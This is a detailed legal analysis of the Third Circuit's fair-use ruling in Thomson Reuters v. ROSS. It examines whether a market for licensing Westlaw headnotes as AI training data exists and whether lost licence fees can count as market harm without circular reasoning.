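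These cases protect an owner's right to refuse to license its work, and that protection extends to Thomson Reuters, but its refusal doesn't prove that a licensing market exists. Television companies do license products like the trivia book, whether or not this one wanted to. The equivalent for headnotes would be evidence that publishers of legal annotations generally license them for AI training.

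Thomson Reuters might license its headnotes for AI training to a company that wasn't a rival, such as the maker of a general chatbot or a bank that wanted a tool for its own lawyers. It owns the Reuters news agency, and in 2024 it told investors that AI licences had added to the news division's revenue. But ROSS, as a rival, would never have been a customer in that market, so its copying didn't cost Thomson Reuters a fee.

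The argument for harm then has to rest on *Campbell*'s instruction to consider what would happen if the same conduct became widespread. If anyone could train on headnotes without paying, the chatbot maker and the bank would have no reason to pay either. This account of the injury is coherent, and I think it is the best one Thomson Reuters has, but it depends entirely on customers who have yet to appear.

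### What AI companies pay for other kinds of text

There is no headnote licence to examine, so the argument for a potential market relies on sales by owners of other text. AI companies now spend large sums on such text.

In May 2025 *The New York Times* licensed its journalism, including its recipes and *The Athletic*'s sports coverage, to Amazon. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported a price of $20 million to $25 million a year. The deal lets Amazon train its models on the articles and also show summaries and extracts to users of products such as Alexa. The academic publisher Wiley reported $40 million of AI licensing revenue for the financial year ending in April 2025, up from $23 million the year before.

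Earlier deals have similar features. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal that paid $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher, for three years of AI training. Authors could decline, and the terms limited how much of a book's text the model could reproduce. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft. In May 2024 News Corp, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI that the newspaper valued at more than $250 million, including credits for OpenAI's services.

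These deals make it hard to argue that nobody pays for training text, but they help Thomson Reuters less as evidence of a market for headnotes. The newspaper deals cover both training and the right to display current articles, and the published prices don't separate the two. A company that pays to show today's news may be paying little for the archive. HarperCollins's offer comes closest to a price for training alone, but it covers whole non-fiction books.

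Book-licensing prices transfer poorly to headnotes, as a rough calculation shows. Westlaw's editors aim to keep a headnote under 800 characters, and a 90,000-word book has around half a million, so the 2,243 headnotes that Bibas found ROSS had infringed would fill fewer than four books. At HarperCollins's rate, licensing them for three years would cost about $18,000, and licensing the whole collection of some 28 million would cost more than $200 million. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because ROSS wanted headnotes for their neat statements of legal questions, while companies that license books mostly want prose in bulk. A court that cites book deals as proof of a market for headnotes should recognize that the deals don't show whether the loss was small or large.

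The nearest comparison in legal publishing is a June 2025 agreement between LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. LexisNexis agreed to supply case law and its citation service for use inside Harvey's product. The agreement shows a legal publisher dealing with an AI company, which Thomson Reuters did not do with ROSS. But Harvey's customers get answers that draw on LexisNexis's material, and paying for that use is different from paying to train a model on the material. The companies did not publish a price.

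Collective licences look more like the evidence in *Texaco*. The Copyright Clearance Center, whose licences decided that case, added AI rights to its annual licence for companies in July 2024. In April 2025 the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency announced a licence for training generative AI, aimed at publishers and authors too small to negotiate for themselves. Such schemes answer the practical objection that a developer can't bargain with thousands of owners one by one.

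That objection has always been weak against Thomson Reuters, because a developer that wants Westlaw's headnotes has to deal with only one company. The American scheme covers only use inside the licensee's own business, so it wouldn't have let ROSS build a search engine for sale. Collective licensing shows that permission to use text with AI can be sold cheaply and on standard terms. It is much more doubtful that publishers would put their most valuable editorial work into such a scheme, where a competitor could license it.

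In its May 2025 report on generative AI training, the Copyright Office considered licensing practical for some kinds of work and doubtful for others, so it treated the existence of a market as something to establish sector by sector. Under that approach, a court would look for evidence of licensing in legal publishing and treat deals for novels or news as background.

### Why the Bartz settlement is not a licence price

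The largest sum in the field is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The court gave final approval in July 2026, and Mills reports that litigants already cite the amount per book, about $3,100, as a benchmark for damages. That amount is not necessarily the market price of training on a book, even though it is close to HarperCollins's $5,000.

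But the payment settled a claim over pirated copies, not over training. In June 2025 the trial judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, though he did not excuse the company's downloading of pirated copies to keep in a permanent library. A copyright owner qualified for the settlement if Anthropic had taken the book from one of two pirate libraries and the copyright was registered in time.

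Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. Alsup held that the scanning was fair use too, and the settlement pays nothing for a book that Anthropic obtained only by buying and scanning it. If $3,100 were the price of training on a book, the copyright owners of the scanned books would have been paid it as well.

The settlement amount reflects Anthropic's risk at trial. US law lets the owner of a registered work claim between $750 and $30,000 in damages without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The case covered nearly half a million books, so even the minimum exceeded $350 million. A defendant facing such damages pays to avoid a verdict, and the sum may be unrelated to what it would have paid for permission.

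Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement released claims about the company's past conduct and required it to destroy the pirated files. The settlement included no licence for future training, so the payment was not a licence fee.

The case may still affect the market indirectly, because developers who have seen how much piracy can cost will probably be more eager to buy text lawfully. But they can do that by buying ordinary copies, as Anthropic did with printed books, and copyright owners don't earn a training fee from those sales.

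### Which date the court should look at

Nearly all of this evidence is too recent to have influenced anyone at ROSS. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, after the copying and, as Skadden points out, well before the rapid growth of generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It agreed to license part of the Associated Press's archive, one of the first large news deals, in July 2023, more than two years after ROSS went out of business.

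It therefore matters whether a court asks if the market was likely when ROSS copied or if it exists when the judges rule. Mills quotes the Third Circuit as saying that the market "is rapidly developing", and the present tense seems to describe the market in 2026.

If the date of judgment controls, ROSS has a real grievance, because people need to be able to judge whether copying is lawful when they do it. The same copying could be fair in 2018 and unfair in 2026 because other companies had signed contracts in between. A defendant would also be worse off the longer its case took, and this one took more than six years.

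On the other hand, a potential market is by definition one that does not yet exist. In 2018 a court could only have guessed whether training licences were likely, but a court in 2026 can check what happened, and it would be odd to make the judges ignore it. It is sounder to ask what was likely when ROSS copied and to treat later deals as evidence of that, discounting any that resulted from something nobody could have expected.

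The recent deals should be heavily discounted as evidence here. They exist mainly because developers of generative AI want enormous quantities of text, whereas ROSS was building an older and more modest kind of product, a search engine that learned from questions with graded answers. OpenAI's payment to a newspaper group in 2024 is weak evidence of whether legal publishers in the late 2010s were likely to sell headnotes to companies like ROSS.

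Better evidence comes from before the AI boom. The Linguistic Data Consortium, based at the University of Pennsylvania, has licensed text collections to developers of language software since the 1990s. In 2008 it released a collection of more than 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, over 650,000 of them with summaries written by library staff. Those summaries are very similar to headnotes, which are also short, professionally written summaries of longer documents. The licence was mainly for research, so it doesn't prove there was a commercial market, but it shows that the idea of licensing text to develop language software was familiar long before ROSS started.

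The other evidence from the time of the copying is LegalEase's contract with ROSS. It gave weak support to a price for headnotes, but it is much more useful on timing because it was an actual sale of data to train a legal AI. Thomson Reuters therefore doesn't need the deals of 2024 and 2025 under Bibas's broad definition of the market, but under the Third Circuit's narrower one it has no sale of headnotes to cite, either from then or now.

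### What ROSS said was missing

ROSS told the panel that there was no market for individual headnotes or for AI training, because it was "the only one[]" that had used headnotes for AI, as quoted by Sterne Kessler. That is literally wrong, since Thomson Reuters had also used them for AI. But the point is serious when applied to outside customers, because a single company's request, which the owner turned down, is weak evidence of a market.

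ROSS's supporters argued for a narrower market definition, under which a court would count harm only to markets for protected expression, which here meant licences for the wording of the headnotes. Lost sales of legal research, or of legal data in general, would not count. This definition has some appeal because the copyright in a headnote protects only the editor's wording.

It would also have shown how little evidence Thomson Reuters had of a potential market. Published accounts of the evidence mention no price that Thomson Reuters had set for training on its headnotes, no talks with a potential licensee other than ROSS, and no internal plan to offer such a licence. Thomson Reuters would have held any such documents and had every reason to produce them.

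ROSS had the burden of proof but offered no evidence of its own on this point. It could have asked Thomson Reuters's executives under oath whether they would ever license the headnotes to anyone. It could also have called people who buy data for AI companies to testify that they had no use for the headnotes. Proving that a market will never develop is harder than proving that it hasn't yet, but neither step would have been difficult for a company that had already hired experts.

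The proper consequence of a thin record is less obvious than Bibas made it seem. The record in *Campbell* contained no evidence on whether the parody had harmed the market for an ordinary rap version of the song. The Supreme Court held that 2 Live Crew, which had the burden of proof, could not win without a trial because of this gap. It sent the case back so that the parties could produce the evidence, rather than giving judgment to Acuff-Rose.

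Thomson Reuters can answer that the parties had already had that opportunity, and that a defendant with no evidence by the end of discovery is not entitled to a trial in the hope of finding some. That is correct, but in 2023 Bibas had thought the same issue fit for a jury. When he changed his mind, he wrote that his earlier concerns were unpersuasive in hindsight, and he did not cite new evidence about licensing.

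Judge Bibas's second view, that a market for legal training data was likely, is defensible because ROSS had tried to buy a licence and then paid LegalEase for memos. But the courts had almost no evidence from either side on whether ROSS's copying would reduce what anyone paid Thomson Reuters for headnotes, and a jury could reasonably have wanted to hear from at least one potential customer.

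## Testing the objection that lost licence fees are circular

The circularity objection, which ROSS and its supporters raised on appeal, is that an owner loses a licence fee only if the law requires a licence, and whether it does is what the court has to decide. Even if Thomson Reuters had found a bank willing to pay to train a search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, ROSS could still have replied that the bank's money was irrelevant. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), filed by law professors in support of Thomson Reuters, tries to rebut this objection.

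The objection dates back at least to *Williams & Wilkins v. United States* (1973), in which a publisher of medical journals sued over photocopies that two federal medical libraries had made for researchers. The Court of Claims refused to count the royalties the publisher might have charged. It reasoned that counting them would assume the publisher had a right to issue licences, which was true only if the photocopying was not fair use.

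### The argument step by step

The objection can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. Under the fourth factor, a court considers whether the copying harmed the market for the work.
2. The owner says that it did, because the copier paid no licence fee.
3. An unpaid fee is harm only if the owner was entitled to charge it.
4. The owner was entitled to charge it only if the copying was not fair use.
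5. Whether the copying was fair use is what the court has to decide.
6. So the court can't use the unpaid fee to help decide it.

The dispute is about premise 3. People who reject it treat the loss as a fact about income, whether or not the seller was entitled to that income. If companies have been paying for permission and stop once they learn they can copy for free, the seller has less money than before.

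The copyright owner does lose a fee, but that is true of every fair use that somebody might have paid for. A reviewer who quotes a novel pays nothing, which leaves a novelist who would have liked to charge for the quotation slightly poorer. Nobody counts this against the reviewer, so there must be some further reason why only some unpaid fees count against fair use.

Lost subscriptions don't raise the circularity problem. If a law firm cancels Westlaw and moves to a rival, Westlaw loses the firm's money however a court later rules on the copying, though the parties may dispute whether the copying caused the loss. An unpaid licence fee is different because a developer that knew its copying was fair would never have paid it.

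### Ten developers and one publisher

A hypothetical example shows the problem with a court counting every lost licence fee. A publisher owns a body of legal text, and ten developers copy it without permission to train their software. Each would have paid $100,000 for a licence if it had needed one.

In case A, all ten developers build research services that compete with the publisher's, and together they cost it $1 million in subscriptions. In case B, all ten build unrelated tools, such as spell-checkers for legal documents, and the publisher loses no subscribers. Counting every unpaid $100,000 fee as harm gives $1 million in both cases, so a court using this measure couldn't distinguish developers that took the publisher's customers from developers that took none.

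Adding the lost subscriptions in case A to the lost fees would overstate the harm at $2 million, because the publisher could never have had both sums. To collect the fees, it would have had to license its rivals, which would then have taken the same subscribers. If the rivals couldn't have built their services without the text, the copying left the publisher $1 million worse off, whether it would have granted the licences or refused them to keep its subscribers. A court that finds harm to both a research platform and a licensing market, as the Third Circuit did, therefore has to base the two findings on different customers.

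Case C is closer to Thomson Reuters's position. Four of the ten developers build rival services, and the publisher refuses to license them. The other six build unrelated tools, and the publisher would gladly sell them licences. Each rival costs the publisher $100,000 in lost subscriptions.

| Invented case | Licence fees unpaid | Subscriptions lost |
|---|---|---|
| A: ten rivals, all offered licences | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
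| B: ten unrelated tools, all offered licences | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| C: four rivals refused, six unrelated tools offered licences | $600,000 | $400,000 |

If the publisher sues one of the four rivals, that rival's copying has cost the publisher $100,000 in subscriptions and nothing in fees, since no licence was for sale. But *Campbell* requires the court to consider what would happen if such copying became widespread. If all ten developers can copy for free, the publisher loses $400,000 in subscription revenue to the four rivals and $600,000 in licence fees from the other six. The harm considered in the suit against the one rival therefore includes licence fees, even though that rival would never have paid one.

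The harm depends on how the court describes the defendant's conduct. If it is "training a rival service on the publisher's text", only the four rivals do the same sort of thing, and the harm is $400,000 in subscriptions and no fees. If it is "training any AI system on the publisher's text", the six unrelated tools also count, which adds the $600,000 in fees. *Campbell* doesn't say how general the description should be.

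Even the broader description doesn't refute premise 3. The six owe the publisher $600,000 only if their own copying is unfair, and a case against a rival doesn't settle that. The *Campbell* question can enlarge a harm that already counts, but it can't establish that an unpaid fee is such a harm.

### The Texaco majority and Judge Jacobs's dissent

In *Texaco*, the case about photocopied journal articles, the majority of the New York appeals court gave only slight weight to the subscriptions the publishers might have lost. It found substantial harm mainly because Texaco had not paid for photocopying licences. The majority therefore had to answer the circularity objection, and accepted much of it. The judges wrote that if an unpaid fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner in every case.

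The majority answered the objection partly with the formula that limits which potential markets count. They also argued that copying without payment is less fair when there is an easy way to pay. On this view, the Copyright Clearance Center's licences removed an excuse for copying. A scientist who needs an article tomorrow and has no practical way to get permission has a better reason to copy than one whose employer can buy a standard licence. The majority thought the reasoning would be circular only if the availability of a licence settled the case against the copier.

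That argument starts from the idea that fair use exists partly for situations in which bargaining is impractical, rather than from the publisher's right to the fee. The law professor Wendy Gordon developed this idea in *Fair Use as Market Failure* (1982), which the publishers' trade association cited in the ROSS appeal. But this idea can't fully explain fair use, because courts excuse some copying for which permission would be easy to buy.

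Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He thought the market in photocopying licences was neither traditional nor reasonable, and he pointed out that only a fraction of journal publishers had tried to collect the fees. He also thought the majority's reasoning was circular. The majority rejected the fair use defence because of harm to the market in licences, but companies wouldn't generally buy those licences until courts rejected the defence.

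*Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007), by the law professor James Gibson, describes how cautious companies buy licences they may not need, courts see the licences and conclude that a market exists, and the next company has more reason to buy one. Owners' rights can grow in this way without anyone having decided that they should. The pattern applies well to AI, because companies began paying for training text while nobody knew whether they had to, and some of them presumably paid to avoid being sued.

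Some licence revenue would survive a ruling that training is fair use, however. A developer may pay for text it can't otherwise get, or for clean files and regular updates. Westlaw is behind a paywall, so even a developer with a perfect fair use defence would need access to the headnotes. A fee for access isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on copyright. But it also isn't quite the kind of loss section 107 covers, and Thomson Reuters can protect it by contract.

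### Licence fees for transformative uses

Later decisions from the same court narrowed *Texaco* by excluding some fees. *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006) concerned an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead, which reproduced seven concert posters and tickets at reduced size. The publisher had tried to license the images, failed to agree on a price and printed them anyway. It had paid other owners for pictures in the same book.

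A working market therefore existed, with a willing seller and a buyer that had shown it was prepared to pay. The court still refused to count the lost fee. It had found the use transformative because the posters were made to promote concerts and the book used them to document history. It held that copyright owners can't take over the market for transformative uses by offering to license them. A publisher's willingness to pay for some images didn't prevent it from relying on fair use for others.

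This decision is hard to reconcile with the view that a real market defeats the circularity objection. If evidence of licensing were all that mattered, the owner of the posters would have had a better case than Thomson Reuters, which has no licensee for its headnotes.

The court put the rule more broadly in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014). University libraries had pooled scans of their books in a database that showed the page numbers where a search word appeared, but none of the text. The authors argued the libraries had harmed an emerging market in licences for digital search, much as Thomson Reuters later argued about AI training. The court answered that lost licensing revenue counts only when the use serves as a substitute for the original, and that searching a book does not replace reading it.

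The rule in *HathiTrust* avoids the circularity because a court decides whether the fee counts by looking at how the copying affects demand for the work, and it can do that without first assuming that a licence was necessary. In the invented example, the fees in case A could count because each rival service replaces something the publisher sells, but the fees in case B would not because a spelling checker does not.

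But the rule disadvantages copyright owners. If a court must find substitution before it counts a lost licence fee, the fee is no longer separate evidence of harm, though it may help the court value that harm.

### The disagreement over AI training in 2025

The Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, took a position closer to the *Texaco* majority's in its report on generative AI training. It thought the fourth factor should count against a developer that trains without a licence where one is available or could feasibly become available. If the obstacles to licensing some kinds of work are insurmountable, the Office reasoned, there is no functioning market to harm, and the factor may favour fair use. The report does not bind courts.

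The Office's test is practical and gives owners a reason to make licences easy to buy. But it would also make the harm in case B depend on how well the sellers have organised themselves. The publisher has lost $1 million if a collecting society offers the spelling-checker companies a standard licence, but nothing if no such licence is feasible, even though the companies have done the same thing with its text. The *Texaco* majority would accept that result, because companies with no practical way to pay have a better excuse. Judge Jacobs would say that publishers had created the harm by setting a price.

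About six weeks after the report came out, two federal judges in San Francisco, ruling two days apart, rejected lost training fees as market harm. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors argued that Anthropic's copying had displaced an emerging market for training licences. Judge Alsup assumed that such a market could develop but held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to it. His holding directly addresses premise 3, and evidence of more licensing deals could not have changed it.

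In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Judge Chhabria excluded lost training fees to avoid circularity. He reasoned that every plaintiff in a fair use case has lost the fee for the use in dispute, so the fourth factor would always favour the owner unless courts left out fees for transformative uses. He considered Meta's use highly transformative, and Judge Alsup thought the same of Anthropic's. Neither judge decided whether lost fees should count when a developer's purpose is much the same as the owner's.

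Bibas had decided the opposite about training fees four months earlier, but the three rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. He had found that ROSS's use was not transformative, so a judge who applied Chhabria's rule to those findings could have counted the fees. The Copyright Office's approach is harder to reconcile with Chhabria's rule, because it would count feasible licensing against a developer even where the training is transformative.

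### Market dilution

Chhabria thought authors could have a case on market harm, but that the plaintiffs had argued the wrong one. In his view, the strongest argument against a developer would be market dilution, meaning that a model trained on books can produce so many competing books that the originals become harder to sell. This can happen even if the new books copy no protected text, because a reader who buys a machine-written romance may not buy the next one by a human author.

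Chhabria expected the effect to vary. A flood of machine-written novels might do little harm to well-known authors but could keep an unknown writer from being noticed. The plaintiffs had barely raised the theory and had no meaningful evidence for it, whereas Meta's expert found no effect on sales of their books. Meta therefore won, but Chhabria warned that developers would often lose on this ground against plaintiffs with better evidence.

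Dilution avoids the circularity objection because the harm is lost sales, which an author suffers whether or not anyone needed a licence. A weakness of the theory is that copyright doesn't normally protect an author from competition by books that copy nothing from hers. Alsup made this point in *Bartz*, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison didn't fit because no schoolchild can write countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

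The Copyright Office had also taken dilution seriously, while acknowledging that the theory was new. The Office and Chhabria therefore agreed about dilution but disagreed about lost licence fees, the more established kind of harm.

ROSS's search engine wrote no text, so neither ROSS nor its customers could have used it to flood a market. But part of Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey* still applies. Aistars and colleagues cited the case for the principle that a product can cause market harm without containing or resembling the plaintiff's work, as long as it takes sales from that work. This principle supports the claim about lost Westlaw subscribers but not the one about licence fees, since Chhabria rejected that kind of claim in the same opinion.

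### The replies in the ROSS briefs

The professors accepted that the reasoning could be circular, but only when the sole harm is the fee that this defendant failed to pay. If there is evidence of a wider market for the same kind of use, they argued, the owner has lost more than a fee it invented for the lawsuit. They listed AI deals as evidence of such a market, including Reddit's agreement to supply Google with its users' posts for $60 million a year.

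This addresses the worry about imaginary markets, because an owner can't defeat fair use by announcing a price that nobody has ever paid. It doesn't address premise 3, because adding up other people's fees doesn't show that the owner is entitled to them. In case B there are ten buyers, and each owes a fee only if its own copying is unfair, so counting all ten increases the possible loss without making it more certain that any of them owes a fee.

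The professors relied on two earlier decisions. In *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), a television comedy had used a poster of Faith Ringgold's story quilt as part of a set, where it was visible for less than half a minute in total. Ringgold showed that a market existed for licensing her art to film and television, and mentioned a request she had turned down. The court thought this was enough to avoid circularity. It reversed a judgment for the broadcasters and sent the case back, without ruling that Ringgold had won.

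*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) is more useful to Thomson Reuters. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let business customers search for and watch clips. Its success showed that customers would pay well for the service, so the court concluded that TVEyes had deprived Fox of licensing revenue. TVEyes said Fox had refused it a licence, as Thomson Reuters refused ROSS, but the court held that this gave TVEyes no right to copy for free. Judge Jacobs, who had dissented in *Texaco*, wrote the opinion.

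His two opinions are consistent if a lost fee counts only when the copy substitutes for the original. TVEyes's customers watched Fox's own broadcasts, and the broadcasters in *Ringgold* used the poster as wall decoration, so in each case the copy served the original's purpose. ROSS's customers never saw a headnote, so Thomson Reuters can't argue that the copies directly replaced the headnotes. It has to argue that the finished search engine substituted for Westlaw.

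In discussing Thomson Reuters's refusal to license ROSS, Aistars and colleagues relied on *Castle Rock*, the *Seinfeld* case, for an owner's right not to license. But under *Campbell*, being refused permission doesn't count against a defendant whose use is otherwise fair, so the refusal doesn't answer the circularity objection.

The Association of American Publishers (2025) argued more broadly that fair use gives nobody "a free ride at the copyright owner's expense" where a market for AI training exists or is likely to develop. It warned that without payment for training, owners would lose markets that are "rightfully theirs" and people would write and publish fewer works.

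The phrase "rightfully theirs" assumes premise 3 in the owner's favour, but ROSS disputed whether the training-data market belongs to publishers. Free riding alone does not make a use unfair, since fair use also lets critics quote a work without paying.

The prediction about fewer works is a better argument, because it gives a reason why copyright owners should be entitled to the fees without assuming that they already are. Congress grants copyrights to encourage people to write, and a new source of income could encourage more writing, though how much more is an empirical question. Westlaw's editors wrote headnotes for subscribers long before anybody wanted them as training data, so the prospect of AI fees can't have been needed to get most of them written. The fees might matter more to a publisher deciding what to commission next year.

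The Association of American Publishers also cited *Bill Graham* as an example of legitimate copying, noting that publishers rely on fair use to print copyrighted images in historical works. Its members evidently accept that an owner can sometimes go without a fee that it wanted and that the copier could afford. Their objection to ROSS must then be that its use was of a different kind, so the objection depends on the association's further argument that AI training isn't transformative.

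### Whether the Third Circuit answered the objection

In Mills's account, the Third Circuit's reasoning does not address the objection, because it concerns only whether a market for training data exists. A court could accept that reasoning and still agree with Alsup that the copyright owner isn't entitled to licence fees from that market.

In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a commentary on the opinion, Brinsa (2026) attributes the result on the fourth factor to ROSS building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. That would be a good basis for answering the circularity objection, since *HathiTrust* counts a lost fee only when the use substitutes for the original work. But the court did not give that answer, and lawyers could cite the decision more confidently for the proposition that lost training fees count if the judges had explained why.

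### Whether ROSS's purpose removes the difficulty

Proving that a licensing market exists does not answer the circularity objection. Such a market existed in *Bill Graham*, and the owner still lost. *HathiTrust* does answer the objection, by counting an unpaid fee if the copying substituted for what the owner sells. A court can decide whether it did before considering licences.

It seems right to count lost licence fees against ROSS. The Third Circuit found its use minimally transformative at best, so the exclusion of such fees that protected the Grateful Dead book, the libraries, Anthropic and Meta doesn't obviously protect ROSS. A small degree of transformation wouldn't save it either, because the court in *TVEyes* thought that service somewhat transformative and still counted the lost revenue.

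However, ROSS's purpose is relevant to fees for uses like ROSS's, and Thomson Reuters doesn't sell licences for those. The use was barely transformative because ROSS was training a rival to Westlaw. If a court describes the conduct the same way under the fourth factor, widespread conduct of that sort means many rivals training on headnotes. Thomson Reuters would lose subscribers to them, perhaps a great many, but no licence fees, because it would have refused to license any of them, as with the four rivals in case C.

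The court can count the lost fees only if it describes the conduct more broadly, as training AI on headnotes for any purpose. That description includes the makers of general chatbots, who are the buyers with the most money. But their use may well be transformative, as Judges Alsup and Chhabria thought training a language model was, and then their fees wouldn't count under *HathiTrust* or *Kadrey*. A court that treats ROSS as a competitor to find that its purpose was the same as Westlaw's shouldn't then treat it as one AI developer among many to find a licensing market.

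Some buyers fall between the two. A large law firm, for example, might want to train a search tool on headnotes for its own lawyers. The tool's purpose would be legal research, the same as Westlaw's, so the use would probably not be transformative. The firm wouldn't sell the tool, so Thomson Reuters would have less reason to refuse a licence. This is very close to Texaco's copying for its own scientists. If many such firms would buy licences, and would stop buying them because companies like ROSS could copy for free, Thomson Reuters has lost fees that a court can count without circular reasoning.

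ROSS's purpose removes the circularity for part of the training-data market, probably a small part, made up of customers who want the headnotes for legal research but don't compete with Westlaw. Before counting a chatbot maker's fee as market harm, a court would have to decide whether the chatbot maker's own copying was fair, and no chatbot maker was a party to this case.

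## Judging how much the licensing finding mattered to the result

The lost licensing market was one of two harms the Third Circuit found under one of the four fair use factors. ROSS might therefore have lost without it, depending on how the court weighed everything else. Brinsa gives the fullest account of the court's findings on each factor. Those findings were worse for ROSS than Judge Bibas's.

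| Factor | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Against ROSS: not transformative | Against ROSS: minimally transformative at best |
| Nature of the work | For ROSS | Slightly for ROSS |
| Amount used | For ROSS: the public never saw the headnotes | Against ROSS: it took more than necessary |
| Market effect | Against ROSS | Against ROSS |

The change was on the third factor. The Third Circuit considered whether ROSS had taken more than necessary, while Bibas, as quoted by Frankfurt Kurnit, had considered how much of the work ROSS made "accessible to a public". ROSS stressed that it had used only a small share of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court answered that the judicial opinions were freely available and that each headnote is a complete work in itself.

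That last point fits awkwardly with the court's view of the market. The court treated a single headnote as the work for the third factor, but considered competition with all of Westlaw for the fourth. The two positions are compatible if Westlaw sells its headnotes as a bundle, but treating each headnote as the work throughout would come close to ROSS's argument that nobody buys headnotes separately. The licensing finding helps Thomson Reuters answer that argument, because a licence to train on headnotes would be a sale of rights in the headnotes themselves.

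### Why the use was barely transformative

The Third Circuit compared how each company ultimately used the headnotes. Westlaw uses them to help researchers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a platform that does the same. Training made ROSS's use slightly different, but the court still saw the same ultimate purpose because ROSS did the training "for the benefit of its legal-research platform", as TechSpot quotes Montgomery-Reeves.

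ROSS relied on the Google Books case, but the court answered that Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading the books and could lead people to buy them, whereas ROSS wanted its customers to stop using Westlaw.

ROSS also relied on software cases such as *Sega*. These are harder to distinguish by the final product, because Accolade won even though its games competed with Sega's. Like Bibas, the Third Circuit answered that the copying in those cases had been necessary, while ROSS used the headnotes because doing so was quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying".

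A footnote in the opinion describes how people at ROSS tried to get into Westlaw. They used the login of a law firm that had invested in ROSS, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo practitioner, and another used a student account without disclosing that he worked for a competitor. The court said this conduct counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters. Good faith may not matter much, since the Supreme Court doubted in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that bad faith has any role in fair use.

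### How the first factor affects the fourth

A copy that serves the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it. *Campbell* explained in 1994 that a plain commercial duplicate serves as a market replacement for the original, while a transformative use makes substitution less certain.

The first and fourth factors can still favor different sides. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), about a silkscreen portrait of the musician Prince based on a photograph, the Supreme Court explained that the first factor concerns whether the two uses have substitutable purposes, while the fourth concerns whether one actually replaces the other in the market or is likely to. A student who photocopies a textbook uses it for the same purpose as a student who buys one, but the publisher loses no sale if the first student couldn't have afforded to buy it.

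In ROSS's case the factors overlapped heavily. ROSS's plan to replace Westlaw made its purpose so similar to Westlaw's and was also the main evidence of market harm. The plan affected the third factor too, because without a transformative purpose ROSS had little to justify the amount it took. Counting the factors as three to one therefore exaggerates how much separate evidence there was against ROSS. Of the two market harms, only the lost licences could have occurred without a plan to compete.

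### The result without a licensing market

The fourth factor would very probably still have favored Thomson Reuters even if the Third Circuit had agreed with ROSS that nobody would ever pay to train on headnotes. Brinsa attributes the court's finding on that factor to ROSS's building a substitute in Westlaw's own market.

The opinion's introduction suggests that the licensing market was not essential to the result. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor by using them for a highly similar purpose", and that the court "therefore" held the use unfair. She did not mention licensing there. Introductions leave things out, but she probably would have included the licensing market if she had thought it essential.

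ROSS would probably still have lost if the court had rejected the licensing claim and also accepted the argument that lawful competition explains the customers Westlaw lost. The fourth factor might then have been equivocal, as it was in *UpCodes*, but UpCodes won because the other three factors favoured it. ROSS had the burden of proof, had lost the first and third factors, and had only slight help from the second.

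In that situation, ROSS could at best have hoped for a chance to produce more evidence, as 2 Live Crew got in *Campbell*. But 2 Live Crew had a strong argument on the first factor because its song was a parody, and ROSS had nothing comparable.

All of this is inference from the court's other findings. The Third Circuit found both harms, so it did not need to decide how the case would have come out with only one.

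### The result without harm to Westlaw

Removing the other harm is more complicated because there are two ways to do it. One is to leave ROSS's product unchanged and suppose that every customer kept its Westlaw subscription and always would. ROSS would still have used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw and taken more than it needed. The licensing harm would then be the only harm weighing against ROSS under the fourth factor.

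Bibas wrote, in a sentence Sag quotes in full, that the effect on a potential market for training data "is enough". He may have meant that this effect alone decides the fourth factor, or only that Thomson Reuters could claim the market without having used the data itself. The Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's order, but that doesn't commit the court to every sentence of his reasoning.

Mills reads the appeals court as having decided that an emerging licensing market "is sufficient to weigh factor four against the defendant", but that wording is his, not the court's. The court had also found harm to Westlaw, so it didn't have to decide whether the licensing harm was sufficient on its own. Even if Mills is right about the fourth factor, ROSS would have lost this version of the case largely because of the first and third factors.

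The other way to remove the harm is to change the product. If ROSS had trained a program that sorts a courthouse's incoming filings by subject, it would have taken no customers from Westlaw. But the program's purpose would also have been different, so a court might well have found the use transformative. That finding would have given ROSS a better justification for the amount it copied and made the lost fee the kind that *HathiTrust* and *Kadrey* exclude.

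Licensing harm is therefore the weakest argument against fair use when it is the only market harm. Thomson Reuters didn't ask for a rule covering every such case. Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* quotes its brief as accepting that there "may be factual circumstances where such copying is a fair use", though not when the copier is making a commercial substitute. Mills summarizes the ruling as saying that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which goes further than Thomson Reuters, the winning side, did.

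The licensing harm could still decide a narrow group of cases, such as one against a law firm that trains a search tool for its own lawyers and keeps its Westlaw subscription. The first factor would be less one-sided in that case because the firm wouldn't be selling the tool, and a lost licence fee might be the only market harm Thomson Reuters could show.

### Whether the fourth factor ranks first

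The licensing finding matters more if market harm carries more weight than the other factors. Bibas followed *Harper & Row* in calling market harm the single most important element of fair use, and Thomson Reuters called it the "most important factor" in its brief.

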